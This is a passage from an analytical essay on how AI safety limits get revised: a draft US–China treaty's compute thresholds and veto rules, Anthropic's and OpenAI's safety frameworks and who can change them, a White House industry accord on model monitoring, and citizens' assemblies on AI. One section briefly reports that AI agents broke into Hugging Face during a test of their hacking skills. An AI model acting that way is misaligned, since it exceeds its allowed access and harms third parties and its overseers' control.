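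A and B could get a stricter limit by waiting. After two years without a revision, the limit's real effect would be about 24.95, and C would accept a correction down to 23.45. But the danger would grow during those two years, and progress isn't always gradual. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery like that would raise the limit's real effect from 24 to almost 24.9, perhaps before any government had changed its mind.

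In MIRI's draft this matters less for the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP than for the threshold of 10²² FLOP, where inspection begins. A run between the two needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and may use only training methods from an approved list. Either government can therefore stop a run that worries it, whether or not the ban's threshold has changed. Nobody checks runs below 10²² FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size could after about 4.2 years produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The inspection threshold is therefore the figure that most needs regular revision, and either government can veto a change to it.

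### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

The drafters argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. But the draft also requires consensus to tighten them, and a fixed limit becomes less strict in effect as AI advances, so the requirement partly works against the treaty's purpose.

The table above suggests moving from unanimity to two of three as a remedy. This would let through 24 more of every hundred good changes and about 10 more of every hundred harmful ones. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, unanimity is therefore better only when passing a harmful change does more than about 2.5 times as much damage as blocking a good one.

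Requiring several bodies to agree plausibly makes sense for loosening a limit. If one of them blocks a sensible increase, society loses some useful products and research, but a mistaken increase could allow an irreversible catastrophe. A needless restriction also does damage, but governments can lift it later. A treaty could therefore require all the bodies to agree before loosening a limit, and fewer of them before tightening it.

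MIRI's draft would need only a small change to do this. The Director-General and either government could tighten a threshold together, while loosening it would still need the Director-General and both governments. On the assumptions in the table, 89% of good tightening would pass, but only 0.8% of harmful loosening would. Letting any one of the three tighten alone would go too far, because about half of all harmful restrictions would then pass. The drafters worry about "overzealous actors" who impose misguided restrictions on the public.

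American law on household appliances has such a one-way rule. The Department of Energy may make its efficiency standards stricter but never weaker. In its last days, in January 2001, the Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to lower this to 20%, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that it couldn't. The rule did what Congress intended, but it also let an outgoing administration bind its successor. If the standard had been a mistake, only a new law could have corrected it. The FRONTIER Act's rule for compute thresholds works the other way. Its under secretary may only raise them, which loosens regulation.

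Rival powers could abuse a one-way rule. A government with a friendly Director-General could restrict the kind of training its rival does best and then refuse to lift the restriction. Governments that foresee this may oppose even sensible tightening, because they could never be sure of getting it reversed. It would help if a tightened limit expired after two years unless two of the three keyholders renewed it, since the coalition behind the limit would have to keep supporting it. That would weaken the protection against loosening, but probably by less than it would reduce the fear of permanent restrictions.

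The treaty could also change the default, so that the limit fell each year unless the Council voted to stop it. A veto would then keep the limit falling. But if the limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² in about 4.2 years. If the research ban had meanwhile held actual progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the limit would by then be about 47 times stricter than intended, and either government could block a correction. A slower fall, with the Technical Body's test results published alongside it, would leave a smaller error to correct, whether the limit was too strict or too loose.

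### Deadlock, two capitals and everyone else

Rule-making by consensus has a poor record on digital security. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, describes the UN expert group on cyberspace, which first met in 2004. The group took about a decade to establish that international law applies in cyberspace, produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015, and deadlocked in 2016–17 over self-defence and the laws of war. The article concludes that such a slow process can't keep pace with AI, but that norms like these are achievable only when the main adversaries take part. Including those adversaries makes a faster process harder to achieve, because they are the countries most likely to block each other.

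In response, MIRI's draft treaty keeps the Council small. If each member independently approves a good change with probability 0.9, a Council of two passes 81% of good changes, a Council of five 59% and a Council of ten 35%. The draft allows new members, but each one would slow revision.

Even a Council of only the United States and China would struggle to agree at present. After their September 2026 summit, the two governments planned a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judges that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Two months later, according to the US treasury secretary, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military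 SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement, and that Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The drafters, however, expect a treaty only after leaders have come to fear superintelligence. Shared fear would make agreement easier, but it may not last for decades, as the treaty is meant to.

Other countries object to the United States and China setting AI rules for them. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, written from India, contrasts the two countries' private channel with the declaration on human control of AI, which other governments launched days before the summit and neither country signed.

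MIRI's draft would put countries outside the Council in a weak position. The Council must send them its proposed amendments with an explanation, and it may invite some of them to its debates, but the amendments take effect once the Council agrees. A country that objected could leave after a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large chip clusters. Other countries could still use force against it after it left if it seemed to be building superintelligence. The Council's members would at least pay the regular budget. MIRI replies that rules the two leading AI powers reject would be worthless, and that nearly every other country would join, though some reluctantly. That may be realistic about who has power, but it gives a Brazilian or Indian government little reason to regard a revised threshold as legitimate.

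Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the treaty would put its factories under monitoring. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then lack even the right to recommend an amendment, while China, which claims the island, could veto any change to the rules for Taiwan's main industry.

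Citizens of the two governing countries would have little more say. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote and normally votes on amendments too, but under this draft the president's representative and China's could rewrite the articles by themselves. The public would also find it hard to judge a revision, because the Director-General may publish detailed test results only if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The drafters defend the treaty against the charge of authoritarianism by comparing it with the alternative, in which perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control the most powerful technology ever built. Control by two governments would be a modest improvement on that.

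The drafters also cite a 2025 public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". These conditions could give scientists and the public each a veto over loosening the limits, but the draft's revision clause contains neither. A treaty could keep tightening as quick as it is now but require a published scientific finding and an open vote in each Council member's legislature before any limit is raised. The vote would be a real obstacle in Washington but a formality in Beijing, since the full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill.

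## Company safety frameworks: rules revised by those they bind

For now, the companies that build the most capable AI models also write the most detailed limits on them, and can revise those limits without any government's approval. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Each document lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company plans for a model that has them.

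California's SB 53 gives such documents some legal weight, because large developers must follow the framework they publish. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but nobody outside the company has a say in the content.

### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board therefore holds the power to revise the policy, and the Trust only advises. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not see a change until it applies.

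The Trust has more power over the directors than over the policy. It elects and removes a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1* that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

If the chief executive proposes to drop a safety test and the trustees object, the board can still approve the change. The trustees could then replace most of the directors, and the new board could refuse any further weakening. But it could restore the test only if the chief executive, or a replacement, proposed doing so. Few trustees would replace most of a board over a single test, so the Trust's power probably matters only for very large changes.

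The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose new members themselves. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Other trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. They are well placed to resist pressure from investors but less able to judge whether a revised test for dangerous abilities is any good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

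Once the share sale is complete, a special share will give the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Employees will get shares that carry votes on a few matters. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

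### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic revised its safety policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. The European Commission was reported to be planning to change one number in its rules, but sixteen months later it had not done so. When readers pointed out that a definition in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was ambiguous, the company corrected it in just over five weeks. The people who write the policy also know what went wrong with the last version, because they had to apply it.

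That knowledge has a drawback, because the people who have it are also the first to find out which rules are inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) records in its version log that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of its framework extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that frequent deadlines produced rushed tests, which may well be true.

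In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft and that they added little to the risk. Eight days later it announced that it had put the standard into force for a new model, Claude Opus 4. An independent regulator might have accepted both reasons, but the company did not need a regulator's approval to make the change.

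Some revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk assessments and to approve the reviewer.

### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. It divides the old rules into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Two new kinds of document partly replace the pledge:

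- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress and states that the goals are not hard commitments.
- A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of the company's models and explains why the benefits justify them.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could take over or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

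Revisions required the board's approval and consultation with the Trust. The changelog does not record how the directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell whether the independent members resisted.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

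The argument against pausing depends on how much Anthropic's presence improves its rivals' behaviour. In an invented example, four rivals each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic has strong safeguards and its own chance is 0.2%, pausing removes 0.2 percentage points of risk. Carrying on is better if its research, example and lobbying reduce each rival's chance by more than 0.05 points, or a twentieth. But the old pledge applied when Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which is when the argument is weakest. If its own chance were then 1%, it would have to cut each rival's chance by more than a quarter for carrying on to be better.

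Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's recent failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying a model called Mythos, aggressively filtering biological information and supporting SB 53.

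These choices are evidence that the company will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but they don't answer Calvin's complaint about the pledge. A company that decides each time whether to delay is asking the public to trust its future decisions. Majone's argument about politicians applies here, since a promise that its maker can revise is least credible when keeping it becomes expensive. Still, admitting that it might not pause was more honest of Anthropic than retaining a pledge it expected to break.

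Version 3.0 did add one stronger check. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. The Trust could veto such a decision, but the board could later delete the clause that gives the Trust this veto, and would only have to consult the Trust first.

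### How a definition moved the rules

In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it contributes to doubling the speed of AI progress. The revision clarified that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, so offsetting a slowdown is not enough.

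Suppose that in the past, better methods and more compute multiplied the effective compute behind AI models by 9 each year. At twice that speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 each year. Now suppose that growth would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI's help but stays at 9 with it. AI has doubled the speed compared with what would otherwise have happened, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the model hasn't crossed the threshold because growth is still 9 rather than 81.

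Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to fear runaway acceleration. But crossing the threshold also triggers the two remaining promises to delay, and it requires outside review if the company has cut important information from the public Risk Report. In Mowshowitz's reading, the share filing describes automated AI research as the core of the business plan. If he is right, the board decides when the company's main commercial goal becomes a safety problem.

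### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and committee

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for each model. The company's leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Changes to the framework itself presumably go through a similar process.

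The advisory group has the technical knowledge but not the power to revise the rules. Its members work for the leaders who may overrule them, so this expert body is even less independent than the US vaccine committee, whose members were employed elsewhere.

The committee is more independent. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, and *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor. According to OpenAI (2025), it can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. This power doesn't give it a vote on the framework. If OpenAI's leaders raised the level of danger at which a model needs extra safeguards, the committee could still delay individual models.

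In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a precursor of Anthropic's change. So by early 2026, two of the leading developers had made some of their rules depend on what their rivals did. Each may wait for the other to strengthen its rules first.

### What the attorneys general obtained

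OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected, could have challenged the reorganisation in court. They attached conditions instead:

- The non-profit appoints and removes the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
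- On safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This condition is in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI.
- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

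Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that any restriction of the non-profit's governance rights requires 21 days' notice, and that the attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over the conditions.

The condition on directors' duties is stricter than the law, which requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public mission. But a director who believes faster AI benefits humanity can approve a looser framework while considering only the mission.

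The attorneys general gained a say in who oversees OpenAI's safety rules, but not in what the rules require. They could object before the change took effect if OpenAI took away the committee's right to stop a release, but the conditions described here would give them no veto if it doubled the amount of risk it would tolerate. They may also be the wrong people to hold such a veto, since their offices have lawyers who understand corporate control but few staff who could judge a test for cyberattack skills.

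Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control held by OpenAI's non-profit "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode suggests that a formal right to dismiss executives gives a board little power if investors and employees side with the executives. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem, and its employees will also have votes.

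### The rewrite after Hugging Face

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during a test of its agents' hacking skills. The announcement came roughly five weeks after the break-in, and no legislature or treaty conference in the earlier cases responded to an accident that quickly. The company also had the logs and engineers needed to work out what had failed.

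But the rewrite left OpenAI to decide how strict its own rules should have been. Lawsuits and nervous customers give a company good reasons to tighten its rules, although these weaken as attention fades. After an air crash, investigators from outside the airline normally publish the cause, and a regulator decides whether the rules must change. OpenAI let outside researchers study the incident, but its leaders still made the decision about the framework.

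### Which approvals are independent

Both companies have several layers of approval, so their rules may look better protected than they are.

| Who | Part in changing the rules | Who can overrule or replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Propose | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Decides | The Trust, for a majority of seats |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advises | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
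| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | OpenAI's leaders |
| OpenAI's leaders | Decide | The company's board, which the non-profit appoints |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees, and can stop a release | The non-profit's board |
| Attorneys general | None | Voters |

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide the power to change their rules among several parties, but this is a weak check because the same people belong to more than one of them. Dario Amodei proposes changes to Anthropic's policy, votes on them as a director and has one of the seven votes over the founders' share. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. At OpenAI, Altman sat on the boards of both the non-profit and the company at the time of the reorganisation.

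Anthropic's Trust comes closest to an independent check on revisions, since its members have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic could make it a real check by changing a few words so that the board needs the Trust's approval to loosen the policy, as it already does to choose an outside reviewer. The directors might object that five part-time outsiders could then block a sensible correction, but the veto would apply only to loosening, so the company could still tighten its rules as fast as it does now.

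None of this would add much legitimacy. The Trust's members choose their own successors, so the people who would suffer from a badly chosen threshold cannot replace them. Anthropic has experimented with public input into the principles that guide its Claude models, but the public has no part in revising the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development, but Mowshowitz infers from the share filing that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

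An evaluator inside the company can see things that a Risk Report leaves out. The Responsible Scaling Policy's detailed terms for outside reviewers give some idea of how useful such access may be. Reviewers and their organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic gives the reviewers a nearly complete report and asks them to publish their views within 30 days, including any disagreement or recommendation for reducing risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate, except where the board and the Trust must approve it. The reviewers can criticise the company publicly, but they can't change a threshold or stop a model.

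On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor, and assign a committee of independent directors to make sure problems are fixed.

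The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", in wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it used to test every new model for help with biological weapons and now tests only the largest, an auditor could still truthfully report that the new control operates as intended. The board committee has more authority than the auditor, but it is part of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such committees. Anthropic's consists of the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

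The accord could shift some power over the rules from each company to the group. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. If they agreed on a demanding standard, no company would have to fear being undercut by its rivals, which would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. But the firms that must comply would still write the standard, and any of them could abandon it.

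Outside scrutiny has more force when it helps enforce a law. If an evaluator found that a company had broken its published framework, California's Attorney General could have grounds to seek a penalty under SB 53. The company could avoid this by amending the framework before doing what the old version forbade. It might not even have to amend its voluntary policy, because a separate document can meet the legal requirements. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, which Calvin criticises for containing no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

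## Citizens' assemblies so far: France, Ireland and early trials on AI

AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks without consulting the people a dangerous model might harm. A citizens' assembly would give some of those people, chosen by lottery, a say. France and Ireland have held large assemblies on climate policy and constitutional reform, and researchers have begun to run smaller exercises on AI. So far the participants have only advised, while presidents, parliaments, companies or referendum voters made the final decision. Some campaigners want assemblies to decide AI rules themselves, so their record as advisers matters.

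### From lottery to vote

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020, and a group of 30 researchers observed it. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, describe how it worked:

1. *Lottery.* The organisers started with 300,000 randomly generated phone numbers and interviewed 11,400 people. From those willing to take part they picked 190, so that the group resembled the French population in age, sex, education, region, type of area and job. The convention was meant to have 150 members, and 159 people eventually took part.
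2. *Briefing.* Climate scientists explained the problem on the first weekend. Over the following weekends members questioned other experts.
3. *Deliberation.* Five groups drafted proposals on housing, transport, food, consumption and work. Between weekends, technical advisers assessed the drafts and lawyers turned them into legal language.
4. *Voting.* Members voted on 44 packages of proposals by simple majority and approved 43, which contained 149 proposals. They rejected only a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28.

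People chosen by lottery can decline to attend. The organisers paid members €84 a day and covered child care, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to come, but they did not select members by opinion. The members cared more about the environment than the French public as a whole. An assembly on AI would probably attract too many people who already love or fear the technology, unless its organisers asked candidates about their views in advance.

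The votes probably overstate how much members agreed. Most packages won at least 85% of the vote, but a member who disliked one proposal could reject it only by rejecting its whole package. The organisers also explained the voting rules only a few hours before voting began, and many members complained.

### What became of the 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in April 2019, after months of Yellow Vest protests, which had begun partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. He promised to send the citizens' measures "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. Terra Nova (2020), a think tank whose director co-chaired the committee that ran the convention, describes the promise as covering only the most fully worked-out proposals, but many people understood it to cover all of them.

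In June 2020 Macron accepted 146 proposals and rejected three: a 4% tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government then rewrote many of the 146 for a climate bill, and people still disagree about how many survived. In early 2021 DW reported that the bill contained about 40% of the citizens' proposals. Foulon and Delage, in *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, written for the consultancy Carbone 4, compared the proposals with the May 2021 version of the bill and found 18 unchanged, 26 missing and the rest adopted in part. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations unchanged and another 51% in modified form.

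The counts differ partly because they cover different dates, and because some look only at one bill. But the main difficulty is deciding whether a modified proposal counts as adopted. The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours. The bill set the limit at two and a half hours, which Foulon and Delage say affected only five routes, all unprofitable for Air France. A minister could count this proposal as adopted while an assembly member objected that it had been gutted. The same disagreement could arise over an AI rule if an assembly proposed outside testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and parliament required it only above 10²⁶.

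Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, which is a bad sign for AI safety rules, since they mostly impose duties. The government also responded more to detailed proposals, which suggests that the convention's lawyers were useful.

In February 2021 the members met again and graded the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. (The news site Modern Ghana reports 3.7.) They gave 2.5 when asked whether the response would achieve the emissions target fairly. About 20 of the 96 valid ballots on the first question were zeros, which Giraudet and colleagues suspect were protest votes. Without them the average would still be about 4.2. The same members gave 7.6 to the idea that citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life, so they blamed the government more than the method. They were judging a draft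 of the law, which parliament did not agree on until July.

Members could bypass the government by asking for a referendum on their proposals, but 60% to 80% voted against doing so for their technical measures. Some thought other voters would know too little or would use the ballot to punish Macron, and others dreaded having to campaign. Yet in surveys of the wider public, every measure included had more than 65% support.

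The public thought less of the convention than of its proposals. By autumn 2020 only 42% of people surveyed had heard of it, and 74% of those doubted that its members were representative. Only 28% of the public trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues. Yet 63% liked the idea of a permanent assembly of 150 that could veto laws, perhaps because many of them trusted parliament even less.

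### Ireland's referendums

Most assemblies have less effect than the French one. Giraudet and colleagues write that politicians have usually picked the conclusions they liked from nearly 200 such exercises, with Ireland an important exception.

Since 1983 the Irish constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which made abortion illegal in nearly all cases. Governments avoided the subject for years. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people with a Supreme Court judge as chair, and it spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the clause in full, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reason, most of them only up to a certain point in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report and backed repeal of the clause. On 25 May 2018 voters approved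 repeal by 66.4% to 33.6%.

The assembly's figure of 64% was very close to the referendum result. The assembly probably didn't cause the shift in Irish opinion, which had been under way for years, but it showed nervous politicians that ordinary people who had heard the arguments were ready for a large change.

A later assembly, on gender equality, reported in 2021. It recommended replacing a constitutional clause about a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. It also recommended protecting families not based on marriage. The government held two referendums on 8 March 2024, with the support of nearly every party in parliament. Voters rejected both amendments, with 67.7% voting against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment.

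The government had changed the assembly's text before the vote. Its care amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and some campaigners for carers and disabled people opposed it as too weak. The family amendment mentioned "durable relationships", and critics said nobody knew what those were. Voters might have rejected the assembly's own version too, but they never voted on it. The defeat does show that politicians can't give their own proposal an assembly's legitimacy just by citing the assembly.

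The Irish model works best for rare decisions. Changing the constitution requires a referendum, so the government couldn't quietly adopt half of the abortion recommendation, as the French government could with flights. But nobody would hold a referendum each time researchers found a cheaper way to train a model. The process also took eighteen months, from the assembly's first weekend on abortion to the vote. In that time, at Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a fifth.

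### Assemblies on AI

An Irish parliamentary committee has proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. According to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, this is one of 85 proposals in the committee's first interim report, which also calls for a national AI office. The Irish government must respond in parliament to an assembly's reports, but this duty is fairly weak. By April 2019 the government had answered only three of the five reports from the assembly that considered abortion.

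The AI Center of EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organised a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery, which corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 38% of the assembly.

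Over two weekends the members listened to experts and politicians, chose five issues and agreed on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a law on responsible use with an independent body to check compliance, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted politicians, experts and citizens to oversee the national strategy together. So a randomly chosen group, asked an open question, recommended several expert bodies and did not ask for citizens to have sole control.

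None of the proposals contains a number that a regulator could apply to a frontier model. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The proposals don't address that danger directly, although the assembly asked in its preamble for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. Four days is a short time to cover work, copyright, schools and crime. A narrower question, such as which models need outside testing, would better test whether an assembly can revise a safety rule.

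### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let 1,002 members of the American public, all adults, supply principles for training an AI model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, which teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial.

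Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers started with 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements, and scored each one for what they call group-aware consensus. To calculate the score, software sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares.

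Suppose the larger group contains two-thirds of participants and 95% of it agrees with a statement, but only 40% of the smaller group does. About 77% of all participants agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers kept the statements with the highest scores, in practice those above about 0.72, so they would have dropped this one. They reworded the ones they kept as instructions to the model, such as to choose the most respectful response.

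They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's own. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
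| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ), nine categories such as disability | Lower bias in all nine | Higher bias in all nine |

Human raters found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's principles therefore made the model less biased with almost no loss of ability, which is good evidence that non-specialists can contribute usefully. It is weaker evidence that they could set a compute threshold, because people can want a chatbot to be fair without having any technical knowledge. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and participants did not decide which principle should take priority when two conflicted.

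The organisers still made many of the decisions. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI and removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, since the model could not do so. Participants voted without meeting or hearing experts, so the exercise was closer to an elaborate survey than to the French convention.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method partly addresses this, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one that the software has identified. But the software identified only two groups. If people with a rare disability made up 5% of each group and were the only ones to reject a statement, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

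The 2023 experiment did not change who decides Claude's rules. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and according to Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies and co-wrote the French study, argues that the 2023 results had already shown that the method works and that the company lacks the will to use it. She has an obvious stake in the method. Still, Anthropic left the public out of the new version after showing that it could include them with little loss in the model's performance.

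### Can ordinary people answer technical questions?

The usual objection to giving an assembly power over AI rules is that people picked at random don't know enough. An eighteenth-century French mathematician, the Marquis de Condorcet, proved a result that helps to judge it. His *jury theorem* concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Each of n members is right with the same probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. With 101 members, a correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes, so the probability of one is

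P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 101.

| Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 16% of the time |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% |
| 60% | 98% |

A large assembly is very reliable if its members do even slightly better than a coin toss. A panel of three experts who are each right 80% of the time reaches a correct majority about 90% of the time, and 101 amateurs who are each right 60% of the time would do better. But a larger group magnifies a shared tendency to be wrong. If each member is right only 45% of the time, the assembly does much worse than a single member would.

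On some questions about AI, people may well start with less than a 50% chance of being right. For example, a fixed compute threshold weakens as training methods improve, but a newcomer could reasonably suppose that it stays equally strict because the number doesn't change. If 55% of an assembly began with that mistake, a vote without a briefing would probably go the wrong way.

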